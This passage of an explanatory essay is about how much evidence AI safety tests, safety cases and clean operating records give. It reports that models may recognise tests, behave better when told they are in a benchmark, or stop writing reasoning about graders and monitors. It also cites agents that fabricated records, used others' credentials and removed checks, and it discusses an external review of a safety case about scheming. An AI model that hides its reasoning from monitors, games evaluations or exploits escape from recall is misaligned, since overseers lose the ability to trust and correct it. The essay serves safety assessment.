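The rate may also be low because the model doesn't mention that it has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues cite measurements by the UK AI Security Institute on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, 4.6. When testers asked afterwards whether an exchange had been a test, the share of tests that the model identified rose from 12.5% in version 4.5 to 45.5% in version 4.6. The share of exchanges in which it raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anyone who relied on the written reasoning would have concluded that the model was recognising tests less often. But a model that identifies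 a test when asked may not have recognised it while working on it.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya found a similar ambiguity in a test that tempts the model to falsify a log. Between a late stage of that training and public release, the share of bad actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and the share of responses with reasoning about hidden graders or monitors fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its reasoning about graders. We should expect a near-perfect result on this test in both cases, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell which is true.

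Recognising a test matters for safety only if it changes behaviour, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Anthropic reported that recognition appeared to have only modest effects in its Opus 4.8 model. In Hsu and Arnesen's comparison, models did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test than in real use. Their success depended on what they guessed the test was for. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen matched test cases to real ones only roughly, but their result suggests that recognition can make a system look worse than it is as well as better.

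A more direct method is to tell the model that it is in a test and see what changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with two Anthropic models on a task that tempts them to cheat. Telling Fable 5.2, in one added sentence, that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced its cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same sentence made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). These results come from a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

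If the figures hold, however, the added sentence would have a large effect on a test. It would raise Fable 5.2's chance of getting through ten independent runs without cheating from less than 2% to about 48%.

### How to make a pass worth more

Imperfect tests still find real faults. Yu and colleagues accept that benchmarks have exposed vulnerabilities. OpenAI runs AI agents that search for failures in its models, and Infobae reports that these agents found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. Even the 95% test is useful when a system fails it, because a failure raises the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 36%.

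This is a good argument for running weak tests, but it doesn't make passing one more reassuring. The 95% test catches 5 out of 100 flawed systems. Even if the staff repair all 5, the other 95 pass with their flaws.

To judge how strongly a pass indicates safety, the staff need an estimate of P(pass | flaw). They can get one by building serious flaws into copies of the system, running the usual tests and counting how many copies pass. If 4 out of 20 pass, the best estimate is 20%, though with so few copies the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%.

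Donnelly and colleagues ran a similar check on methods for detecting test recognition from a model's internal activity. They trained a model to print a particular symbol in its answer whenever it took a question for a test, but never to mention tests in its reasoning. None of the three families of detection methods they tried could reliably predict the symbol from the model's internal activity. The model mostly recognised questions that looked like exams and seldom printed the symbol on the safety tests, so the result may not carry over to subtler kinds of recognition. Even so, if a laboratory finds no sign of recognition with such methods, that is only weak evidence that there was none.

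In an ideal blind trial, the AI system can't tell whether it is being tested, and the people judging the results don't know which copies have planted faults. Keeping the judges blind is easy, and it would make it harder for staff to explain away bad results as the Deepwater Horizon crew did. Hiding the test from the AI system is getting harder. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks more realistic tests help but are not enough. According to Infobae, OpenAI has found that even simulations based on real conversations can contain small inconsistencies that reveal the test, and that tests which seem realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

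It also helps to write down in advance which results will count as a failure and how many times the test may be repeated. Rae and Alexander observe that the final pressure test on Deepwater Horizon would have failed under a strict reading of its own criteria. Mayo has the same concern about researchers who keep collecting data until something looks significant, since this can produce support for almost any claim. Criteria fixed in advance would not have helped the battery manufacturer, whose scanners could not show the defects, but planted debris would have exposed that problem at once.

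Even so, staff can plant only the kinds of fault that somebody has already thought of.

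## What doubt is left once every known objection has been answered?

Suppose the laboratory's staff have tested the monitor against every kind of fault they could think of and answered every objection raised. The director still needs some idea of how much doubt is left. Engineers who write safety cases have proposed two standards for judging this. One is a count of the objections the staff have removed, and the other requires a case that no overlooked objection could overturn.

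### Counting the doubts removed

*Eliminative Induction*, by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, starts from Francis Bacon's idea that confidence in a claim should grow only as people identify reasons to doubt it and remove them. Engineers call this approach eliminative argumentation. On this view, a successful test increases confidence only if it removes a particular doubt.

Defeaters differ in which part of an argument they attack. Take the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. A rebutting defeater, such as "Tweety is a penguin", contradicts the conclusion. An undermining defeater, such as "Tweety is really a bat", attacks the evidence. An undercutting defeater, such as "Tweety belongs to a species that flies, but is too young to fly yet", attacks the step from the evidence to the conclusion.

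The director might argue that the monitor is reliable because it flagged every planted action. A forbidden action that it missed in real use would rebut that claim. If the staff had tested last month's version, that would undermine the evidence. And if the planted actions were easier to spot than real ones, the evidence would still be true, but the conclusion would not follow from it.

If people have identified *n* defeaters, or reasons for doubt, and eliminated *i* of them, their confidence is "*i* out of *n*". Goodenough and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. Experts had reviewed the keypad and found no ambiguities, and the logs contained no user errors. There were six reasons to doubt this evidence, such as that the experts might have reviewed an old design. Four could be eliminated, so the confidence is four out of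 six. The other two were that the users in the trials, or the conditions, might have been unusual.

This score is not a probability. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, point out that two out of four is not the same as one out of two, because it leaves two doubts instead of one. Scores also can't be compared between arguments. In their example, a program has four blocks of instructions, and a tester is looking for errors so gross that any run through a block would expose them. One successful test runs through three of the blocks, for a score of three out of four. But the program has only two possible routes and the test followed one of them, so a tester who counts routes gets one out of two from the same evidence. For Goodenough and colleagues, the important result is the list of remaining doubts, which shows the staff where to work next.

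But *n* includes only the doubts that somebody has raised. Suppose one team spends an afternoon reviewing a monitor, thinks of three defeaters and answers them all. Another team spends three months on the same monitor, thinks of forty and answers 38. The first team alone has a full score, which Goodenough and colleagues would call "total (Baconian) confidence", and only because it stopped looking early.

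They concede in a footnote to the 2012 work that nobody will ever identify every defeater, just as no hazard analysis will find every hazard. Their keypad example includes a separate defeater for the possibility that the designers have missed a relevant design error. Including it is honest, but this doubt then carries the same weight as any other on the list, such as the worry that a single press might register twice. Somebody also has to decide when to cross it off, and no test of the keypad could justify that decision.

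### The demand that no doubt has been overlooked

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) develops indefeasibility, a stricter standard that Rushby had proposed for safety cases. A case meets it if its authors have dealt with every doubt they know of, and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. They may knowingly accept a few small doubts. But the case fails if there may be doubts that nobody knows about, so the afternoon's review would not be good enough.

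Bloomfield and Rushby want every step of the case to be deductive, meaning that the supporting claims guarantee the conclusion instead of merely suggesting it. If the staff argue that the monitor is safe because it deals with three dangers, they must also claim that there are only three and give evidence for that claim. A named person then has to argue about whether there are undiscovered flaws. If nobody can support the claim, the staff should mark the gap. A separate team can also write a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe.

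*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of an electrician who has installed a light. The electrician's case is that the light is in order because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are in order, and there is nothing else to consider. A reviewer objects that all three may work today and fail soon afterwards. Switching the light on again would not answer this objection. The case left out how long the light should last, so the electrician has to rewrite it to include that.

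No one who takes the standard literally could know that a case meets it, since there may always be a doubt that nobody knows about. Before the reviewer spoke, the electrician would sincerely have said that nothing was missing.

The word "credible" makes the standard easier to meet, but people can judge the credibility only of doubts they have thought of. Bloomfield and colleagues concede much of this. They allow for less than full confidence even in a case judged indefeasible, because that judgement may depend on a hazard analysis, which "can never be declared perfect". They express the remaining doubt as a probability, calculated by adding up the doubts about the separate parts unless there is reason to adjust it. If a case depends on 20 claims and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%. One of the 20 would be the claim that the list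 of dangers is complete, and someone would still have to estimate its probability.

Indefeasibility is therefore more useful as an instruction to the people searching for objections than as a result they can report. An outsider can at least check whether the staff wrote a countercase and who worked on it.

### Estimating what the reviewers missed

A known but unrepaired flaw is much easier to deal with than an undiscovered one. Suppose someone points out that the monitor skips very long log entries. The staff can count those entries, work out what the system could do in one, and compare what a repair would take with the risk of leaving things as they are. They might even release the system without the repair, after limiting the length of entries. They can't do any of this for a flaw nobody has found. The director can only ask how good the search was, and how much a search of that quality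 tends to miss.

There is a simple way to estimate this from two reviewers who work separately. Say the first finds 12 flaws and the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, and so seems to catch about half of all flaws. If the second reviewer's 10 are about half of the total, there are 20 flaws. Together the reviewers have found 16 (12 + 10 − 6), so about 4 remain. In general,

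estimated total = (flaws on the first list × flaws on the second list) / flaws on both lists.

Biologists use the same formula to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They tag one catch, release it, and count how many fish in the next catch have tags.

The estimate is shaky because the numbers are small. If the lists had shared 5 flaws instead of 6, the formula would have given a total of 24, with 7 still to find. If they had shared 7, it would have given about 17, with 2 still to find.

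A bigger problem is that some flaws are harder to find than others, usually for both reviewers. Suppose there are really 40 flaws. Ten are obvious, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of noticing any one of them. The other 30 are obscure, and the chance is only 10%. On average each reviewer will find 12 flaws, 9 obvious and 3 obscure. About 8.4 will be on both lists, nearly all of them obvious. The formula then gives a total of about 17, and since the reviewers have found 15 or 16 between them, they will conclude that one or two are left, when there are really about 24.

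The reviewers agree mostly because the same things are obvious to both, so their agreement makes them look more thorough than they are. Flaws that neither could notice don't affect the estimate. If both reviewers think only about the monitor's list of forbidden actions, neither will find the slow bad advice, and the formula would give the same answer if there were a hundred more flaws like it.

The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers divide the work between them, since they will then find few of the same flaws however thorough they are. But reviewers of the same system usually have similar training and read the same documents, which makes the estimate too low. The director should probably treat it as a rough minimum, which will be more reliable if the reviewers come from different fields and write down their lists before they talk to each other. The method is most useful when the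 estimate is high, because if two reviewers looked at the same material and found mostly different flaws, there are clearly more to find.

### An outside review of a real safety case

In 2025 the AI laboratory Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, which let outsiders search the case for flaws. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) reports the results of one such search. Six people spent about one day a week on the review for three months, using the method that Bloomfield and Rushby had devised.

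The safety case concerned a model that secretly pursued aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that such a model would need certain abilities to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro had done too poorly in tests to have them. To avoid influencing one another, the six reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts. Later, two of them went through the argument step by step, taking one branch each and then criticising each other's work. The team also looked for counterexamples, checked the research DeepMind cited, and wrote three countercases.

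The reviewers listed 20 defeaters and marked ten as ones that DeepMind had already noted. The other ten were new. For example, the reviewers found that the main claim was broader than the argument for it, that DeepMind had assumed human oversight would work without giving evidence, and that the tests mainly examined the model without the tools and software that would surround it in use. They also thought that one pass mark might be arbitrary.

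One of DeepMind's premises was that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Against this, the reviewers cited the faulty software update that the security company CrowdStrike released in July 2024, which disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers. Causing the disruption required no unusual skill at hiding things. The accident was public knowledge long before DeepMind published its case, so someone looking for counterexamples could have found this flaw without any new information.

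DeepMind may have missed fewer than ten real flaws, because some of the objections overlap, and it might be able to refute others or might have considered them and left them out. The company explained its main claim to the reviewers before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the main text of the review reports no reply, so all ten objections remain open for now.

Barrett and colleagues also set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, and they applied the standard for a deployment decision. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case for such a decision or had meant it only as research. They praise the case as unusually explicit about its argument and some of its weaknesses.

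A part-time team of reviewers with little access to the company found serious gaps that DeepMind had not listed. A rule that allowed deployment as soon as DeepMind had answered its own ten objections would not have covered them. The reviewers' list was probably incomplete too. When they reread their first notes at the end, they found several important points they had not followed up, including that the case considered what the model could do but not how likely it was to do it.

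The review also shows how easily someone could misuse the overlap formula. The reviewers had read DeepMind's list of 10 of these defeaters and copied all 10 into their own list of 20, so the overlap doesn't show how many flaws either group would have found alone. Someone who applied the formula anyway would get a total of 20 and conclude that there are none left to find.

### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

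Even a good estimate of the flaws that remain does not tell the director how dangerous they are. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include the possibility of an unsound argument in an estimate of risk. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

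In words, the total risk is the risk if the argument is sound times the chance that it is sound, plus the risk if it is unsound times the chance that it is unsound. Experts who calculate a risk usually report only P(*X* | *A*), the risk if the argument is sound, because they assume that their calculation is correct.

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so you think there is only a one in a thousand chance that it is unsound, and only a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. Together these give a one in a million chance of catastrophe, about a thousand times the risk the report stated. If the catastrophe did happen, the report's argument would almost certainly have been unsound.

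The correction matters only when the stated risk is very small. Adding 0.001 percentage points would double a risk of 0.001%, but would raise a risk of 10% only to 10.001%.

To estimate how often scientific arguments are unsound, Ord and colleagues begin with retractions, in which a journal withdraws a published paper. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues estimated that the rate would rise to between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many papers with serious flaws are never retracted, so Ord and colleagues treat these figures as a lower bound.

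Ord and colleagues also look at arithmetic errors. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time when they give drugs, although lives depend on it. People who calculate catastrophic risks are probably more careful and have more time to check, but they are unlikely to be many orders of magnitude more accurate. Ord and colleagues therefore consider one mistake per thousand simple calculations a reasonable estimate. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

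An argument can also fail because its model or underlying theory is wrong, which more careful arithmetic would not fix. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, the designers predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. It reached 15 because their model had left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. He could not have allowed for the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody yet knew existed.

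### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues apply the formula to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that was about to start running when they wrote. Some people feared that it, or a similar machine in the United States, could create a black hole or a form of matter that would consume the Earth.

Physicists had already calculated that the chance of the American machine producing the dangerous matter was below two in a billion per year. Their main evidence was that cosmic rays have long caused similar collisions throughout space without destroying the stars. The calculation had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the physicists had calculated.

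The argument did turn out to have a flaw. In 2005, when the machine had already been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would be here to observe the Earth's destruction. They corrected the argument and calculated a new upper limit on the risk, below one in a trillion per year.

The destruction of the Earth would have killed at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. Suppose society would accept an expected loss of at most 1,000 lives from the Large Hadron Collider. The probability of disaster then has to be below 1,000 / 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 in ten million. Ord and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that only 1 in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality is unsound. That still requires

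P(*X* | not *A*) < 0.00000015 / 0.0001 = 0.0015, or 0.15%.

With their more usual figure of 1 in 1,000, the limit would be 0.015%. They thought it too bold to assume such a low number without an argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be treated as final. They presented the numbers only as an illustration.

They do praise the physicists Giddings and Mangano for giving three arguments about black holes in a row, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail. Any black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should also keep their electric charge, and in that case cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger. If both claims were wrong, the survival of certain dense stars would show that a black hole could not consume the Earth quickly. If each argument had an independent 1% chance of being unsound, the chance that all three were unsound would be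 one in a million. But all three depend on current physics, so a deep enough mistake there could make all three unsound, just as one corrosive liquid can disable several valves.

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford. That figure may follow correctly from the calculation, but accepting it as an estimate of the actual risk would require almost unimaginable certainty, either that the argument is sound or that the collider would be harmless even if it weren't.

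### Does the formula inflate every fear?

The obvious objection is that P(*X* | not *A*) is itself a guess, and a high enough guess can make any activity look dangerous. Ord and colleagues agree that people have very little idea what the number should be. They use the formula to calculate how low it would have to be for the collider to be acceptable, and leave the collider's defenders to justify a number that low.

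But this is a problem for the defenders only if higher numbers are plausible, and many flaws in an argument leave its conclusion true. For example, correcting the flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom found made the limit on the risk even lower.

The estimated risk therefore depends on what "unsound" means. If it includes every rounding error, unsound arguments are common, but the errors seldom matter enough to conceal a real danger. If it includes only mistakes that remove all reason to believe the conclusion, unsound arguments are rarer, but disaster is more likely when one is relied on. Someone who combines the error rate from the first meaning with the danger from the second will overestimate the risk. Several of the error rates that Ord and colleagues cite, such as those for drug doses and statistical results, fit the first meaning better.

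We can make the guess less arbitrary by asking how likely the disaster would have seemed if nobody had written the safety argument. This likelihood is the starting risk. If a mistake makes the argument worthless but isn't itself a sign of danger, then P(*X* | not *A*) equals the starting risk, and the second half of the formula is the starting risk times the chance that the argument is unsound. So an argument with a one in a thousand chance of being unsound can reduce the starting risk by a factor of a thousand at most.

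On this reading, the formula can't raise a risk estimate above its starting point; it only limits how much an argument can lower it. It also shows that the two sides of the collider debate really disagree about the starting risk. If that risk was one in a million, an argument with a one in a thousand chance of being unsound leaves about one in a billion, or 6.5 expected deaths, well below the limit of 1,000. If it was 1%, the same argument leaves one in 100,000, or 65,000 expected deaths, far above the limit. Improving the calculation in the safety report will not settle a disagreement this large.

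Ord and colleagues also consider whether their reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this is harmless. They reply that nobody knows of any way dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. This reply works for pencils, but it doesn't help in the many cases where someone has described how a new technology could cause a disaster without giving much reason to believe it. There, the initial estimate of the risk needs its own support, such as similar projects that went wrong or a mechanism that specialists have tried and failed to rule out.

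It is only fair to apply the formula to both options, because the argument for delaying a project may also be unsound.

If a report puts a risk at one in a billion, allowing for mistakes in its argument will nearly always raise the estimate, because the true risk can be lower by at most one in a billion but could be higher by far more. The objection that uncertainty about an argument could just as well mean a lower risk holds for ordinary risks, but not when the stated risk is this small.

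Ord and colleagues apply the formula to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion from the earlier example. The remaining 10% chance that the risk is one in a million still raises the overall estimate to about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

Suppose the laboratory's safety case puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million. The director thinks there is a 2% chance that the case is unsound, and would have put the risk at 5% without it. The formula gives 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%, which is a thousand times the stated risk. If the staff refine their calculations and lower the stated risk to one in a billion, the director's estimate will hardly change.

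A second safety case that depended on different assumptions would help much more. If it also had a 2% chance of being unsound, independently of the first, the risk would fall to about 1 in 50,000. But if there is a 1% chance of a single mistake that makes both cases unsound, the risk can't fall below 0.05%, so the second case can at most halve it.

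## How much can a long record without failures show?

A safety case covers only the dangers its authors considered. A record of use can also provide evidence about other dangers, because a flaw nobody has thought of may still cause a failure that staff notice. Suppose the laboratory has run its AI system on 1,000 tasks under supervision, and nothing has gone wrong. How much this should reassure the director depends on how long the record is and how closely future use will resemble it.

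### The rule of three

Let *p* be the failure rate, meaning here the chance of a failure on any one run. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* of them all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

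*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the "rule of three", the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after 1,000 clean runs is about 3 in 1,000. The laboratory would need about three million clean runs to support a claim that the failure rate is at most one in a million. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) cites a RAND Corporation analysis which found that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that they match this rate. That distance is 3 divided by the human rate.

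The 95% means that if the rate were above 3/*n*, the chance of a clean record would be at most 5%. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the rate is below 3/*n*. To get a probability for the rate itself, the director has to start with some belief about it and apply Bayes's theorem.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Critical systems on airliners must meet a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that this limit is reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure. But they argue that testing cannot show that complex software meets the limit.

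They assume that failures come at a constant rate *λ* per hour, that the tests are representative of real use, and that the observer starts out treating every value of *λ* as equally likely. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, Bayes's theorem gives the rate a probability density of *t*₀ exp(−*λt*₀). The chance of lasting a further *t* hours is then

∫ exp(−*λt*) *t*₀ exp(−*λt*₀) d*λ*, taken from 0 to infinity, = *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

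If *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half. For someone who knows nothing else about it, a system that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of running for another year without failing. The engineers would need to see a billion hours without a failure before they could expect even odds of another billion, and a single copy of the system would take about 114,000 years to run that long.

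The odds depend on the observer's starting belief. Littlewood and Strigini use one that they themselves call rather unrealistic, which treats absurdly high failure rates as just as likely as low ones. If the observer instead starts with a density proportional to 1/√*λ*, which favours low rates, their general formula gives a 71% chance of an equally long failure-free run and a 50% chance of one three times as long. These better odds still hardly matter to someone who has tested for 1,000 hours and needs a billion.

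A strong starting belief doesn't make the testing more informative either. In another of their examples, engineers have tested a system for 1,000 hours without failure and want to conclude that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. One starting belief that would lead to this conclusion already gives the system a 46% chance. The test raises that to 50%, so nearly all the confidence came from the starting belief.

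Finding and fixing faults also becomes slower as a program improves, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the 130th failure came after nearly twelve times as much testing as the 40th, but the expected time to the next failure had risen less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

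Very reliable software can still exist. American telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people knew the switches were this reliable only because very many copies had been in use.

### Combining a safety argument with a clean record

The laboratory has a safety case as well as a record, and together they should support a stronger claim than either alone. Bayes's theorem can combine them, but it requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few experts could honestly supply all of those. An expert may be able to say only that they are 90% sure the rate is at most one in a million.

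Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, showed how to work with such a statement. They considered every set of starting beliefs that fits the statement and used the one that gives the worst result, a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The worst result here is the highest expected failure rate, which is also the chance that the next run fails.

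Before any runs, the worst case is a 90% chance that the failure rate is exactly one in a million and a 10% chance that the system always fails, which gives an expected failure rate of about 10%. A single run without a failure rules out a system that always fails, so after 1,000 such runs the worst case must involve a less obvious flaw. The table shows what happens if the claim of one in a million is false and the true rate is one of four higher values.

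| Failure rate if the claim is false | Chance of 1,000 clean runs at that rate | Chance that the claim is false, after the record | Expected failures per million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 0.0005% | 1.0 |
| 1 in 960 | 35% | 3.8% | 40 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 9.1% | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 9.9% | 1.9 |

A flaw that causes a failure in one of every 100 runs would almost certainly have caused one during the record. A flaw that causes a failure in one of every 100,000 runs would probably have gone unnoticed, but it adds little to the risk. The worst flaw is in between, with a rate of about one in 960. It had a 35% chance of causing no failures during the record, and it would cause many in future. With a 3.8% chance that this flaw is present, the expected failure rate is 3.8% of 1/960, plus a little under one in a million from the case where the claim is true. This comes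 to about 4 in 100,000, or forty times the claimed rate.

The same thing happens with a record of any length. A flaw with rate *z* contributes to the expected rate in proportion to *z*(1 − *z*)ⁿ, which is largest when *z* is close to 1/*n*. If *x* is the doubt about the claim and *y* the claimed rate, the worst-case expected rate is roughly

*y* + 0.37 × *x* / ((1 − *x*)*n*).

After 1,000 clean runs, if the director is 90% sure of the claim, strengthening it from one in a million to one in a billion lowers the worst case only from 40 per million to 39. Becoming 99% sure of the original claim would lower it to about 5 per million. As with the chance that a safety argument is unsound, doubt about the claim matters far more than the number in it. If the director stayed 90% sure of the original claim, about 41,000 clean runs would lower the worst case to two per million.

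The worst case never falls below *y*, however long the record, because the expert has given no reason to expect a lower rate. Bishop and colleagues show that it can fall below *y* if the expert thinks the system may have no faults. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that the failure rate is at most 5 in 10,000. After 1,000 clean runs, the worst case is still just over 5 in 10,000. If the expert were also 90% sure that the system had no faults, the worst case after those runs would be about 0.3 in 10,000.

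The software that would shut down Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor was supposed to fail in at most one emergency in 10,000, but in the early 1990s the industry's experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler backup system could provide more of the protection. Bishop and colleagues recall that, at one stage, people seemed to reason that they were fairly confident of one in 10,000 and could therefore treat one in 1,000 as certain. Without a record of trials, supporting the one in 1,000 figure this way would take 99.91% confidence in the stronger claim, while 90% confidence would be enough if there were also about 45 trials without a failure. Extensive testing after the reactor got its licence did support the weaker figure.

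The safety argument can greatly reduce the testing needed, if confidence in it is justified. In the driving example, a company might be 90% sure beforehand that its cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues calculate that it would then need 69 million fatality-free miles, instead of 275 million, to be 95% sure that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers. A company that was only 10% sure beforehand would need 476 million.

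A worst case is always the worst case for a particular claim. The beliefs that give the worst expected failure rate are not the ones that give the worst chance of getting through the next 1,000 runs without a failure. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, analyzed several claims about future runs. An assessor who starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely needs 4,602 runs without a failure to support each claim, while one who keeps only a few of the probabilities in that starting belief, and assumes the worst about the rest, needs between 39,000 and 52,000.

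### When the runs are not independent

The method assumes that the runs are a fair sample of future use, that staff recognise every failure, and that the system stays the same. If the 1,000 tasks included bad advice whose harm was slow to appear, and nobody recognised it as a failure, the record only seemed free of failures. Even an accurate count can mislead if it leaves out what kind of failure occurred. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a car's safety monitor whose log doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers. They found that claims based on such logs can be dangerously optimistic even when assessors try to use the logs cautiously.

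The runs also have to be independent, and often they aren't. Inputs that make a program fail tend to come together, so it may run well while conditions are easy and then fail many times in a row. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models this with two probabilities, the chance that a run fails and the chance that a run fails if the previous one failed. If the second is 100%, the system either always fails or never fails, so clean runs after the first add no evidence. A system with a failure rate just above one in 10,000 could then pass any number of tests with a probability of almost 0.9999.

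They imagined three assessors who were 60%, 63% and 83% sure that a system's failure rate was at most one in 10,000. Each allowed a 5% chance that successes and failures cluster in this way. As failure-free tests accumulated, their worst-case confidence at first rose almost as fast as if the tests had been independent. It then levelled off and eventually fell towards zero.

More clean tests can reduce confidence in a system, as a simpler example shows. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the laboratory's system has a failure rate of one in a million, with independent runs, and a 10% chance that it instead has a serious flaw which the present tasks can never trigger. The chance of the flaw is still about 10% after 1,000 clean runs, but it rises to 69% after three million. This is because a flawed system is certain to have a clean record on these tasks, while the better system would probably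 have failed at least once in three million runs.

This result assumes that the system must have some faults, but a faultless system would also never fail. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in which allowing for that possibility removes much of the problem. The fall is also a worst case, so success need not alarm a reasonable person. But the director should still ask why the record is clean. If all 1,000 tasks were similar, or if the system could recognise that it was being tested, the laboratory may have only a few independent trials.

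### When the system or its surroundings change

Engineers often want to cite a product's record to justify using it in a new environment. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) discusses what such an argument needs. A good record can mislead, as the Ariane 5 explosion showed. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody knew how to measure the difference between two environments well enough to predict a program's reliability in one from tests in the other.

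Changing the system causes a similar problem. A repair may introduce a new fault, which could be arbitrarily bad. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) recommends asking experts how much a change is likely to have altered the system's reliability, because old data are often a poor guide to the new system and there may never be enough new data to correct an estimate based on them.

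For an AI system, a gain in ability may matter more than a programming mistake. If the old model never broke into another computer because it didn't know how, its clean record doesn't show whether a more capable model would refrain. The monitor's record may not hold for the new model either, even if the monitor is unchanged, because it has only had to catch the old one. Zhao and colleagues note the same problem in cars, where updates to the part that learns can change the situations that a separate safety system has to handle.

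Part of the old record can still be used. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) shows how, using the example of a self-driving car that has driven in a city in winter without failing and will now drive there in summer. Assessors are 80% sure, for each season, that the car fails in at most one traffic situation in 10,000. They are also 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because it has fewer situations with hazards such as rain and poor visibility.

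The assessors want to know whether the summer rate is below one in 1,000. With 200 clean summer situations and no winter record, their worst-case confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter situations raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more clean summer situations would. A longer winter record would soon stop helping, because no amount of winter driving can show whether summer is worse. For a move from summer to winter, the assessors could hardly claim 90% confidence that conditions were no worse, so the old record would help even less. The example also assumes the car itself doesn't change, and the three researchers leave software updates to future work.

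### Before and after a point of no return

The laboratory gathered its record while staff were watching and could switch the system off. After release, the system will deal with strangers and run alongside software that nobody at the laboratory has seen, and people may come to depend on it. The record is still useful for failures that could have happened in either setting, such as a crash on a very long input. But some failures could not have happened before release, such as the system exploiting the fact that the laboratory can no longer recall it.

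For those failures, the number of relevant runs is zero. If the director is 90% sure the system will be safe after release, and nothing connects the two settings, the worst-case chance of failure on the first run goes back to about 10%.

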